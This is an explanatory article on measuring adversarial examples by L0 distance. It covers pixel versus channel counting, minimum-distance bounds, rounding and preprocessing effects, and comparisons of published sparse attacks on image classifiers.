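# Measuring adversarial examples by L0 distance and comparing attack methods

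## Adversarial examples and the L0 distance

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong, usually while a person would still get it right. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) credits Szegedy and colleagues with first pointing out such examples in image classifiers. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot and colleagues, 2015) describes one of Szegedy's examples, in which a neural network labelled an image of a vehicle as an ostrich after changes that humans could not see.

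To compare such alterations, researchers need a distance between the original input and the altered one. The L0 distance is the number of input values that differ, no matter how much they differ. Changing one pixel from black to white gives an L0 distance of 1, and so does brightening one pixel slightly.

### What a classifier computes

A classifier takes an input and returns one of m labels. The input is a list of n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ). For a greyscale image, each number is the brightness of one pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. A neural network turns this list into m raw scores, one for each class. These are the logits, Z(x). The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities:

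F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

For instance, softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's answer, C(x), is the class with the largest probability. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so this is also the class with the largest logit, and many attacks work on the logits directly. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the largest of the other logits. If the first class in this example is correct, the margin is 1. Once an attack pushes the margin below zero, the classifier is wrong.

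Training a network means computing how its error would change with each of its parameters, then adjusting the parameters to reduce the error. The same calculus applies when the parameters are fixed and the input varies. The result is the input gradient, which contains one derivative for each input value. If the derivative of the margin with respect to some pixel is −3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 lowers the margin by about 0.03. This estimate is for small changes and can be badly wrong for large ones.

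Papernot and colleagues illustrate such derivatives with a toy network trained to compute the logical AND of its two inputs after rounding. Where either input is close to 0, the derivative is small, so a slight change to the input has little effect on the output. The derivative rises sharply along the border between the two answers, where two points that differ only slightly can get opposite answers. An attacker can therefore use the derivatives to identify which inputs are worth changing.

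### What the attacker wants and knows

A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, such as 6 for an image of a 7, while an untargeted attack may produce any wrong label. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the smallest untargeted change to an image can never be larger than the smallest targeted change. Carlini and Wagner study only targeted attacks, while *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a newer L0 attack, studies untargeted ones. Carlini and Wagner's L0 distances would therefore tend to be higher even if both papers had used equally good search methods on the same model.

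Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. Papernot and colleagues rank five levels of knowledge, from full access to the training data and the network down to a collection of past inputs and outputs. Most later work distinguishes white-box attacks, which use the model's parameters and gradients, from black-box attacks, which use only its outputs. Carlini and Wagner call white-box access a realistic assumption because an attacker with only black-box access can train a substitute model, attack that, and use the resulting examples against the target. Cinà and colleagues assume white-box access because they want to know how a model performs in the worst case.

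### The search as an optimisation problem

Write δ for the list of changes, so that the altered input is x + δ. In Carlini and Wagner's formulation, the attacker has to

minimise D(x, x + δ)
subject to C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

where D is the chosen distance and t the target label. For an untargeted attack, the condition C(x + δ) = t becomes C(x + δ) ≠ y, where y is the correct label. The last condition, the box constraint, keeps every value between 0 and 1, since a pixel cannot be blacker than black. If the classifier already gets the original image wrong, an untargeted attack has nothing to do, and the answer is δ = 0.

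Image files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, a restriction that the formula leaves out. Carlini and Wagner solve the problem with continuous values and round afterwards. If rounding spoils the result, they repair it by changing one pixel value at a time.

A minimum-norm attack searches for the adversarial example with the fewest changes, while a fixed-budget attack searches for any adversarial example with at most *k* changes, where *k* is the budget. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) divides attacks into exact attacks, which guarantee a result, and heuristic attacks, which don't. An exact minimum-norm attack always finds an adversarial example with the fewest possible changes, and an exact fixed-budget attack always finds one within the budget if one exists.

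### Four distances, one example

We have not yet specified the distance D. Four distances are in common use, and we can see how much they differ by comparing two attacks on a greyscale image, one that changes a single pixel by 0.9 and another that changes nine pixels by 0.1 each.

| Distance | How to compute it | One pixel changed by 0.9 | Nine pixels changed by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Count the values that differ | 1 | 9 |
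| L1 | Add up the sizes of the differences | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| L2 | Square the differences, add them, take the square root | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| L∞ | Take the largest difference | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Changing one pixel by a large amount is a much smaller change in L0 distance than spreading the same total change over many pixels. It is a larger change in L2 and L∞, and the two are equal in L1. Calling an alteration "small", or an attack "better" because its alterations are smaller, is therefore meaningful only once the distance is specified.

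The names come from the Lp distance, which is (Σ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p) for p of 1 or more. L∞ is the limit of this distance as p grows. L0 is the limit of the sum, without the outer root, as p shrinks towards zero. Any non-zero number raised to a tiny power is close to 1, so with p = 0.01, a change of 0.9 adds 0.999 to the sum and a change of 0.1 adds 0.977. In the limit, each adds exactly 1.

Researchers took up L0 because some attackers, and some faults, can change only a few inputs but can set those to any value. A camera may have a handful of dead pixels. Someone who has broken into three of a factory's two hundred sensors can make those three report any reading. An L∞ limit of 0.1 would rule out both cases. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) assumes an adversary who can change at most k pixels but can set each of them to any value. Cinà and colleagues also see a diagnostic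 use for L0, since the few values that are enough to change a model's answer are the ones to which it is most sensitive.

A defence that works against faint changes across a whole image may not work against drastic changes to a few pixels, so it needs a separate test for those. *USAD* (2026), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, mainly uses L2 and L∞ attacks but includes an additional experiment on images with 10 to 100 altered pixels. The full detector caught almost all of those too. These results don't show that L0 measures what people notice, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which distance comes closest to doing so.

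### Why the count is hard to minimise

Papers often write "L0 norm", but the count is not a true norm, because doubling a change must double its norm. If the second attacker above changes the nine pixels by 0.2 instead of 0.1, the L1, L2 and L∞ distances all double, but the L0 distance is still 9. The count can still fairly be called a distance because it meets the other requirements of a norm. It is zero only when nothing has changed, and the count for two changes made in succession is never more than the sum of their separate counts.

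Because the L0 distance does not depend on the size of each change, it also cannot be minimised directly by gradient descent, the standard method for minimising a function, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the function fastest. If an attacker has changed one pixel by 0.9 and shrinks the change to 0.5, then 0.1, then 0.001, the count stays at 1. It drops to 0 only when the change is exactly zero. The derivative of the count is therefore zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist, so it gives gradient descent no direction in which to shrink the change.

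The number of changed pixels is also not a convex function. If one solution changes only pixel A and another changes only pixel B, their average changes both pixels. Methods that rely on averaging solutions or moving gradually between them therefore lose their guarantees.

An attack can get around the flatness of the L0 distance by minimising a smooth approximation of it. Cinà and colleagues replace the count of changed input values with the sum of δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + 0.001), where δᵢ is the change to the i-th value. A change of 0.9 adds 0.999 to this sum, a change of 0.1 adds 0.91 and a change of 0.01 adds only 0.09, so the sum has a gradient that an attack can follow.

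A second difficulty is that the input gradient is reliable only for small steps, while an attacker who may change only a few pixels has to change them a lot. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested how much this matters by comparing, partway through an attack, the gradient's prediction for altering one more pixel with the true effect on the margin. On nine classifiers of small colour photographs, most of them built to resist attack, the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.28. On five classifiers of larger photographs it was between −0.21 and 0.04, so the predicted sizes were close to worthless.

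Cinà and colleagues describe finding the fewest changes, or minimum-L0 solution, as NP-hard, citing a 1997 result by Davis and colleagues that concerns sparse approximation in general, not neural networks. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A computer can check an adversarial example quickly by counting the changed values and running the classifier once. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would yield a quick method for every problem in NP. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. Whether quick methods exist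 for such problems is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026. Fortnow believes they do not.

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) study whether flipping at most k inputs can change a model's answer when every input is 0 or 1. The number of flips is exactly the L0 distance. The question is easy for a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose the model answers yes when 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ is at least 5, and all four inputs are 1, for a total of 10. Each flip lowers the total by that input's weight, whatever happens to the other inputs, so the attacker can flip inputs from the largest weight down until the total falls below 5. Flipping x₁ and x₂ lowers it to 3, and no single flip is enough. For networks with hidden layers of ReLU units, which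 output max(0, x), Barceló and colleagues prove that the question is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP). The effect of one flip in such a network can depend on all the others, so picking the most helpful input at each step no longer guarantees the smallest set.

Marro and Lombardi prove that, for inputs with finer gradations, attacking ReLU classifiers is NP-complete for every Lp distance with p above 0. This covers L1, L2 and L∞, but not L0. To prove it, they build a network that computes a logical formula, so that finding an adversarial example amounts to finding values that make the formula true.

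All these theorems are about the worst case. Marro and Lombardi say they chose their networks without considering how likely such networks are to arise in practice, and a trained image classifier may be much easier to attack than the worst case. Fortnow observes that even if P differs from NP, practical solvers could keep working well on the problems people care about. NP-hard problems also do not necessarily need exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that solves 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, in less than exponential time. This refuted a hypothesis that many hardness results had relied on, as Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. The algorithm is still far from quick in the sense above. For L0 attacks, nobody has an efficient method guaranteed to find the fewest changes for every network. Trying every possibility is infeasible because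 an image of 1,024 pixels has about 3 × 10²³ different sets of ten pixels, even before choosing their new values.

### Three datasets

Most published L0 distances come from three collections of labelled images. MNIST holds handwritten digits in greyscale, CIFAR-10 holds tiny colour pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet holds photographs in 1,000 classes. Carlini and Wagner used all three in 2016, and Cinà and colleagues still describe them as the most popular for this kind of test. ImageNet classifiers accept different image sizes, so the figures below are for Inception v3, the network Carlini and Wagner attacked.

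| Dataset | Image size | Pixels | Input values |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, greyscale | 784 | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 1,024 | 3,072 |
| ImageNet (Inception v3) | 299 × 299, colour | 89,401 | 268,203 |

Twenty altered pixels are 2.6% of an MNIST digit, 2% of a CIFAR-10 picture and about 0.02% of an Inception v3 input, so a raw count means little without the dataset and model. For the colour images, it also matters whether the author counted pixels or colour values, since each pixel has separate red, green and blue values.

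## Counting pixels or counting colour channels

A colour image has three channels, which hold its red, green and blue values. If an attacker changes a grey pixel, with the values (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), to pure red, (1, 0, 0), all three values change. The L0 distance is then 1 if we count pixels and 3 if we count channel values. Researchers report both counts as "L0 distance", and some call a single channel value a "pixel". Any L0 distance reported for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet could therefore be either count. The two counts are the same for MNIST, because its greyscale images have only one channel.

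### How far apart the two counts can be

Number the pixels of an image i = 1, …, n and the channels j = 1, 2, 3, and write δᵢⱼ for the change to channel j of pixel i. Let [δᵢⱼ ≠ 0] stand for 1 if that value changed and 0 if it did not. The two counts are then

pixel count: pix(δ) = Σᵢ maxⱼ [δᵢⱼ ≠ 0]
channel count: ch(δ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ [δᵢⱼ ≠ 0]

*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) uses the first formula for colour images. The maximum is 1 if any of a pixel's three channels has changed, so each pixel adds at most 1 to the distance.

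A changed pixel adds exactly 1 to the pixel count and 1, 2 or 3 to the channel count. Adding up over all pixels gives

pix(δ) ≤ ch(δ) ≤ 3 · pix(δ)

The channel count equals the pixel count when the attack changes one channel in each pixel it modifies, and is three times the pixel count when it changes all three. An attack that changes 30 channel values therefore changes at least 10 pixels and at most 30. The pixel count can't exceed n, the number of pixels in the image.

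These bounds hold for each image, so they also hold for the average and the median over a set of images. An image with n pixels has 3n channel values, so dividing the inequality by n shows that the share of pixels changed is between one and three times the share of channel values changed.

*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) uses a more general count that includes both of these. It groups the input values and counts the fewest groups needed to cover every changed value. The result is the pixel count if each group holds the three channels of one pixel, and the channel count if each value is its own group. Larger groups, such as rows, columns or square patches, give coarser counts. For example, five separate patches of 3 × 3 pixels count as 5 patches, 45 pixels or up to 135 channel values.

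### When a ranking survives conversion

A factor of three can change which attack looks better. Suppose attack A fools a classifier by changing all three channels of 10 pixels, and attack B does it by changing one channel in each of 15 pixels. Attack A has the smaller L0 distance if we count pixels (10 versus 15), but attack B has the smaller distance if we count channels (15 versus 30).

| Attack | Pixel count | Channel count |
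|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 |
| B | 15 | 15 |

A needs fewer changes by pixel count, and B needs half as many as A by channel count. Neither result is a mistake.

Some rankings hold in either unit, though. Suppose a paper reports channel counts of a for attack A and b for attack B, with a smaller than b. A changed at most a pixels and B changed at least b/3, so A also changed fewer pixels if b is more than 3a. The same threshold applies if the reported figures are pixel counts, because A then changed at most 3a channel values and B at least b. With a smaller gap, the order may change, and readers can't tell from the published counts alone. For example, an attack reported at 20 changes ranks ahead of one reported at 61 in either unit, but could fall behind one reported at 59 when the unit changes.

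This rule converts the counts of finished images, but it doesn't tell us how few changes an attack could have made if it had been designed to keep the other count low. An attack limited to 10 pixels can change all three channels of a pixel without raising its pixel count, so it will usually do so, even where the second and third channels contribute little. This raises its channel count unnecessarily. Similarly, an attack that picks channel values one at a time may spread them over more pixels than it needs to, because its limit doesn't depend on how many pixels it changes. A fair comparison therefore has to run each attack in a version designed to minimise, or stay within a limit on, the count used for scoring.

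### The case for each count

Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colours differs. They do not consider a distance meaningful if it lets an attacker change one colour plane without the others. Zhong and Liu also call counting pixels more meaningful than counting colour channels. The practical argument for counting pixels is that many real disturbances affect all of a pixel's colours at once. Croce and Hein give the examples of failed pixels, a sticker on a refrigerator and dirt on a windshield.

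Pixel count also has a mathematical advantage, because it doesn't depend on how the file describes colour. Darkening a grey pixel from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) changes all three numbers when they represent red, green and blue. If the same pixel is described by hue, saturation and brightness, as in many photo editors, only the brightness changes. The channel count is 3 in the first case and 1 in the second, although the picture is the same, while the pixel count is 1 in both.

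L0 distance counts input values, so counting channels follows its definition more directly than counting pixels does. The mathematics of an attack doesn't require grouping those values in threes. If the purpose is to find which inputs a model is most sensitive to, it is useful to learn that the model's output depends on a pixel's red value and not on its green or blue values. Channel count also extends to data without pixels. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) applies its method to a malware detector as well as to image classifiers, and for the malware detector only input values can be counted.

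For some faults, the physical argument for counting pixels is weaker than it looks. In most digital cameras, each sensor element records only one colour, and software fills in the other two from neighbouring elements. One dead element can therefore disturb several pixels, by different amounts in different channels. A corrupted byte in an uncompressed image file changes exactly one channel value. The appropriate count depends on what the attacker or the fault can change.

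### What published attacks count

In the 2016 first version of their paper, Carlini and Wagner define L0 distance as the number of coordinates that differ, and they describe a colour image as a list with three coordinates per pixel. Taken literally, this definition counts channels, but in a footnote they count pixels instead. In the 2017 version they still count pixels, but relax this rule for comparisons with other attacks. They describe the saliency-map attack, their main L0 competitor, as counting channels. The caption above the 2017 results for MNIST and CIFAR-10 doesn't specify a counting rule.

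A reader of the CIFAR-10 figures therefore has to work out whether they count pixels or channels. One clue is that the average for Carlini and Wagner's own attack rose from 4.15 changes in the first version to 13 in the second, while the average on greyscale MNIST fell from 22.3 to 16. Switching from pixels to channels would raise the CIFAR-10 average but not change the MNIST one. The switch can't be the whole explanation, because the authors also changed other parts of the experiment between versions, including the set of test images.

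The 2017 version also uses "pixel" to mean both a whole pixel and a single channel value. Carlini and Wagner explain that the saliency-map attack could not run on ImageNet because searching all pairs of pixels would take an estimated 2³⁶ steps, or about 69 billion. That is roughly the square of 268,203, the number of channel values in an Inception v3 input. The square of its 89,401 pixels is about 8 billion. But they also write that ImageNet has 114 times as many pixels as MNIST, which is the ratio of 89,401 to 784. Counting channel values would make the ratio 342.

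A reader also can't infer the unit from the name of an attack. Croce and Hein's 2019 results report an average of 16.1 changed pixels on CIFAR-10 for SparseFool, an attack that uses L1 distance as a stand-in for L0. Three years later, the Sparse-RS paper, which they both helped write, lists SparseFool among the attacks that count channels. The same paper lists an adapted saliency-map attack among those that count pixels, whereas Carlini and Wagner describe the original as counting channels.

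Zhong and Liu state explicitly that their attack, Sparse-PGD, counts pixels. Its design enforces this by storing the locations of its changes in a mask with one entry per pixel, although it stores the size of each change separately for every channel. Selecting a pixel therefore lets the attack change all three of its channels.

Cinà and colleagues count colour channels. In their tests of σ-zero, they set every attack to change input values independently, which gives 3,072 values on CIFAR-10. Two of the attacks, Sparse-PGD and an earlier gradient attack by Croce and Hein, were designed for whole pixels. Using one unit for all the attacks is better than mixing units, but the results don't show how these two perform in the setting they were designed for.

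The two papers show how misleading it can be to compare budgets in different units. Zhong and Liu let their attack change 20 pixels on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist L1 attacks. Its two variants cut robust accuracy to 17.9% and 18.8%, so the network was wrong on more than 80% of the images. Cinà and colleagues let the same two variants change 24 colour-channel values on a network trained by the same method, and found success rates of only 31.8% and 36.2%. Theirs was the smaller budget, because changing 20 pixels can change up to 60 values. Zhong and Liu also ran the attack for more iterations, so the unit may not explain the whole difference.

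### One attack, both counts

Sparse-RS allows a cleaner comparison because Croce and colleagues ran it under both rules with the same budget and networks. They call the two settings "pixel space" and "feature space" and warn that results from the two are not directly comparable. To switch to feature space, they treat the colour image as a greyscale image with three times as many pixels and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

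The table gives their results at a budget of 24 for two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained to resist L2 attacks and the other L1 attacks. Each figure is the share of images the network misclassifies under attack, which is 100% minus its robust accuracy. CornerSearch is an older attack by Croce and Hein that also works under both rules.

| Attack | L2-trained, 24 pixels | L2-trained, 24 channel values | L1-trained, 24 pixels | L1-trained, 24 channel values |
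|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | 85.7% | 63.4% | 81.0% | 38.3% |
| CornerSearch | 59.3% | 43.2% | 64.9% | 29.4% |

For the L1-trained network, Sparse-RS succeeds about twice as often when it can change 24 pixels as when it can change 24 channel values. Croce and colleagues expected this network to resist the channel attack especially well, because that attack's changes are close in L1 distance to those used in the network's training. Each channel value can change by at most 1, so changing 24 of them gives an L1 distance of at most 24, while changing 24 pixels, with three channels each, can give up to 72.

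The choice of count also affects which network looks more robust. Under CornerSearch, the L2-trained network is more robust when we count pixels, but the L1-trained network is clearly more robust when we count channels. Under Sparse-RS, the stronger attack, the L1-trained network is more robust by either count, but its lead grows from 4.7 percentage points when we count pixels to 25.1 when we count channels.

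The gap is much smaller on undefended ImageNet networks, which are so easy to fool that even a budget counted in channels is nearly always enough. With a budget of 50, Sparse-RS fooled a standard VGG network on 98.2% of images when counting pixels and 92.8% when counting channels.

Changing at most k channel values changes at most k pixels, so a perfect attack would never do worse with k pixels than with k channel values, though real attacks sometimes do. ADMM, another attack in the same ImageNet comparison, reached 30.3% on the VGG network with 50 pixels and 32.6% with 50 channel values. Its pixel version must have missed some adversarial examples within its budget, because those found by the channel version also met that budget. Sorting results by unit can therefore reveal a weak search as well as prevent an unfair comparison.

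### The AutoAdversary example

*AutoAdversary* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that its attack on a CIFAR-10 network needed 320.1 changes on average, which it gives as "10.42% pixels". In a CIFAR-10 image, 320.1 is 31.3% of the 1,024 pixels and 10.42% of the 3,072 channel values. A footnote explains that the paper treats the three channels at each position as independent units and calls each one a pixel. The percentage is easy to quote without this footnote, and it is then wrong under the ordinary meaning of "pixel".

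The bounds above give a range for the true pixel count. If the attack always changed all three channels of a pixel, 320.1 channel values would be 106.7 pixels, or 10.4% of the image. If it never changed more than one channel per pixel, they would be 320.1 pixels, or 31.3%. The published percentage is therefore the lowest that the true share of pixels could be. The same calculation works for the attack's other results. In the table, the size limit is the most that any single value may change.

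| Dataset and size limit | Reported changes | Reported "pixels" | Possible pixel count | Possible share of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 320.1 | 10.42% | 106.7 to 320.1 | 10.4% to 31.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 131.3 | 4.27% | 43.8 to 131.3 | 4.3% to 12.8% |
| ImageNet, 8/255 | 5,591.5 | 2.08% | 1,863.8 to 5,591.5 | 2.1% to 6.3% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 12,855.0 | 4.79% | 4,285.0 to 12,855.0 | 4.8% to 14.4% |

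Sometimes readers can infer the unit from the reported numbers. For a simplified version of the attack, Li and colleagues report 2,435.5 changes, or 79.28% of pixels, on images that have only 1,024 pixels, so they must be counting colour channels.

The three-times rule shows which of their comparisons must also hold in pixels. At the 8/255 limit on CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein's gradient attack, called PGD in the paper, needed 1,199.7 channel changes. That is 3.7 times AutoAdversary's 320.1, so AutoAdversary must also have changed fewer pixels. The saliency-map attack needed 440.8 channel changes and GreedyFool needed 486.2. Both counts are less than three times AutoAdversary's, so either attack might have changed fewer pixels than AutoAdversary did.

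On ImageNet at the same limit, PGD needed 11,989.0 changes, only 2.1 times as many as AutoAdversary, so the rule no longer settles which attack changed fewer pixels. PGD selects whole pixels, and its CIFAR-10 figure of 1,199.7 is almost exactly three times 400, which suggests that it changed all three channels of about 400 pixels in each image. If it behaved the same way on ImageNet, it changed about 3,996 pixels there, while AutoAdversary changed between 1,864 and 5,592. PGD may therefore have changed fewer pixels on ImageNet, although it succeeded on only half of the images and AutoAdversary succeeded on all of them.

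Li and colleagues note that changing the size of one network's output would let AutoAdversary work with whole pixels. Running that version would answer the question directly.

### How small a change still counts

Both formulas test whether a change is exactly zero. Computers store most fractions approximately, so adding a change to a pixel and later subtracting it can leave a difference of about 0.00000001, and an exact test then counts that pixel as changed.

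Some attacks also leave small changes behind because of how they represent pixel values. Carlini and Wagner keep values between 0 and 1 by writing each altered value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w. Since tanh approaches −1 and 1 but never reaches them, no finite w gives a perfectly black or white pixel. Most of an MNIST image is perfectly black background, so an exact test could count nearly the whole background as altered unless a later step restores the original values.

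AutoAdversary multiplies each change by a mask value from a sigmoid function, whose output is always between 0 and 1 but never exactly either. For example, a mask value of 0.000045 multiplied by a change of 8/255 gives a difference of about 0.0000014. To avoid such tiny differences, Li and colleagues make the sigmoid steeper during the attack until its computed output is exactly 0 or 1.

The obvious remedy is to count a value as changed only if |δᵢⱼ| is greater than a tolerance τ. But the classifier still receives the changes that the count ignores. If an attack shifts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.001 and the tolerance is 0.002, the count is 0, even though the shifts may have fooled the network. To use a tolerance safely, one has to reset every ignored value to its original and check that the classifier is still wrong.

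Cinà and colleagues build this check into σ-zero. They found that their smooth approximation of L0 distance, used alone, led the attack to change every input value, most of them only slightly. The attack therefore resets all changes below a threshold to exactly zero at each step, and records a result only if the image still fools the network afterwards. The threshold starts at 0.3, which is 76 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, and then moves up or down during the search. Because the reset comes before the test, the exact count includes only changes that were present when the image fooled the network.

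Attacks without such a step can end up with very large counts. In the same experiments, SparseFool had a median of 3,070 changed values out of 3,072 on one CIFAR-10 network, although 50 or fewer were enough for about a fifth of the images. The attack may have needed to alter almost the entire image in the typical case, or the count may include many changes too small to matter. The median is consistent with both explanations, but reporting the count at several tolerances, and checking the classifier's answer at each one, would show which is right.

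### Rounding to 256 levels

The 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file are 1/255 apart (about 0.0039). If the original image is on these levels, rounding the altered image to the nearest level erases every change smaller than half a step, about 0.002. Rounding can therefore lower the L0 distance, as ignoring changes below a tolerance would, but it can't raise the distance, because unchanged values are already on a level and stay there.

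Many programs convert a fraction to a whole number by cutting off everything after the decimal point. If numerical error has turned an original brightness of 128 into 127.99999, rounding to the nearest level restores 128, but cutting off the fraction gives 127. This creates a change that the attack never made, and it may happen across much of the image. A similar error occurs when the original photograph has been resized and its values lie between levels. If only the altered image is rounded, nearly every value counts as changed, so both images need the same rounding.

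When rounding undoes an attack, Carlini and Wagner repair the image one value at a time. Each repair that changes a previously unchanged value increases the L0 distance, so the distance must be measured after the repair. They report success only for images that have been through this process.

Other attacks avoid the issue by using only extreme values, which rounding leaves unchanged. Carlini and Wagner point out that the saliency-map attack sets the values it changes to either 0 or 255. CornerSearch and Sparse-RS use only the eight colours in which red, green and blue are each fully on or fully off. These attacks can still select more pixels than they change, because painting a black pixel black changes nothing.

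### Cropping, normalising and resizing

A photograph often goes through several steps before it reaches the network, and the L0 distance can differ from one step to the next. The CIFAR-10 network in the 2016 version of Carlini and Wagner's paper was trained on random crops of 24 × 24 pixels from the original 32 × 32, which reduced each image from 1,024 pixels to 576. Their average of 4.15 changed pixels would be 0.7% of the crop and 0.4% of the full image. Cropping does not change the count if the position of the crop is fixed, because changing pixels outside the crop cannot affect the network's output.

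Normalising is riskier. Many networks subtract a fixed number from each channel and divide by another. This acts on every value separately, so unchanged values stay unchanged and both counts stay the same. But dividing by 0.25 makes every change four times as large, so a tolerance of 0.002 has to become 0.008 to have the same effect.

The network just described instead adjusted each crop to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the adjustment depends on the whole crop. Raising one of the crop's 1,728 channel values by 0.9 raises the average by about 0.0005, and subtracting the new average shifts all the other values too. An exact count of changed values would be 1 before this step and about 1,728 after it.

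Attacking after the adjustment doesn't solve the problem. If the attack changes one value at that point, the average is no longer 0, so no photograph could have produced exactly this input. Converting the input back with the original average and standard deviation gives a photograph with one changed value, but the pipeline then adjusts that photograph using its new average and standard deviation. The network therefore receives a slightly different input, and the attack may no longer work.

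Resizing can distort the count even more. Zhong and Liu test their attack on traffic signs whose original images range from 15 × 15 to 250 × 250 pixels, and they resize all of them to 224 × 224. In the smallest images, each original pixel becomes about 223 new ones, so changing 20 pixels after resizing affects less than a tenth of the area of one original pixel. An attacker who has to alter the image before it enters the system could not make a change that small. In the largest images, 20 pixels after resizing cover the area of about 25 original pixels.

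Any step that mixes neighbouring pixels has a similar effect. JPEG compression, for example, stores an approximation of each 8 × 8 block of pixels, so saving an altered image as a JPEG can spread a change in one pixel over the whole block.

### What a paper needs to report

For others to compare an L0 distance with their own, the paper has to give the unit, pixels or channel values, next to the number and not only in a footnote. A percentage needs its total, such as 1,024 pixels or 3,072 channel values. The paper also has to give the size of the image used for the count and say whether the original and altered versions were compared before or after cropping, resizing and normalising. If the count used a tolerance, the paper has to give its value and scale, and confirm that the classifier was still wrong after every change below the tolerance had been removed. It also has to give the rounding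 method and say whether the count includes repairs made after rounding.

Stating which count each attack was designed to keep low is just as important. Publishing both counts for every altered image removes the uncertainty of converting between them, but an attack designed to keep one count low is still at a disadvantage when measured by the other. If an attack has a version for each unit, as Sparse-RS does, researchers can run both. If it has only one, they can still release the original and altered images, from which anyone can compute either count at any tolerance.

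## The smallest change found and the smallest that exists

Suppose an attack fools a network by changing nine pixels of an image. Nine changes are enough, but a better search might have found an adversarial example with only four.

The minimum distance is the smallest L0 distance at which any adversarial example exists for a given input and model. Write ‖δ‖₀ for the number of non-zero entries in the list of changes δ. For an untargeted attack, the minimum distance is

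d*(x) = min { ‖δ‖₀ : C(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ }

The smallest number of changes that can produce an adversarial example, d*, depends on the image, the model, and whether we count pixels or channels, but not on the attack. A successful attack with nine changes gives an upper bound, d* ≤ 9. A failed attack gives no bound, because an adversarial example may exist among inputs the attack didn't search.

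A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a guarantee that no change of up to k values alters the model's answer. A certificate for k = 5 means that the minimum distance d* is at least 6, and the nine-pixel attack shows that it is at most 9. We know d* exactly only when the two bounds are equal, for example when there is a certificate for k = 5 and an attack that succeeds by changing 6 values.

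A lower bound is much harder to prove than an upper bound, because the proof has to rule out every set of k pixels and every combination of new values for them.

### Minimal and minimum

A set of pixels is sufficient if some choice of new values for those pixels fools the classifier. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any one pixel makes it insufficient, and minimum if no set with fewer pixels is sufficient. Every minimum set is minimal, but a minimal set can be much larger than the minimum.

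Proving that a set of pixels is minimal also takes far less work than proving that it is minimum. A sufficient set stays sufficient when we add pixels to it, because the attacker can leave the extra pixels unchanged. We can therefore prove that a sufficient set of ten pixels is minimal by checking that none of the ten sets of nine pixels inside it is sufficient. Proving that it is minimum on an MNIST digit requires ruling out all of the roughly 2.9 × 10²⁰ sets of nine pixels in the image.

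Each of these checks has to cover every brightness the nine pixels could take. A faster test restores one pixel to its original value and keeps the other nine at their altered values. Even if the classifier then gives the correct answer, different values for the nine pixels might still cause an error, so this test doesn't prove that the set is minimal.

### A linear classifier

For a linear classifier with two classes, sorting the inputs by their effect gives the minimum distance even when the inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, not only 0 or 1. Suppose the margin is 4x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ + 0.6 and the inputs start at (0.5, 0.25, 0.9), so the margin is 3. An input's largest push is the most that changing it alone can lower the margin while its value stays between 0 and 1.

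| Input | Weight | Original value | Most damaging value | Largest push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| x₂ | −2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.5 |
| x₃ | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

No single push reaches 3, so one change is not enough. The two largest add up to 3.5 and lower the margin to −0.5, so the minimum distance is 2.

The inputs have to be sorted by their pushes, not their weights, because an input with a weight of −10 has no push if its value is already 1. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) gives the rule for inputs with any range of allowed values. It also extends the rule to whole colour pixels by adding the pushes of each pixel's three channels and sorting the pixels by their totals.

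With more than two classes, we can find the untargeted minimum distance by repeating the sorting for each wrong label and taking the smallest result. The targeted minimum is harder to find because the target's logit has to exceed all the others at once. A single sorted list is not enough, since a change that raises the target's logit relative to one class may lower it relative to another.

Even a linear classifier can have a minimal set that is larger than the minimum. If we add three more inputs to the example, each with a largest push of 0.9, and keep the margin at 3, the four pushes of 0.9 add up to 3.6, which is enough to fool the classifier. Dropping any one leaves 2.7, which is too little, so these four inputs form a minimal set twice the size of the minimum.

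### When two inputs matter only together

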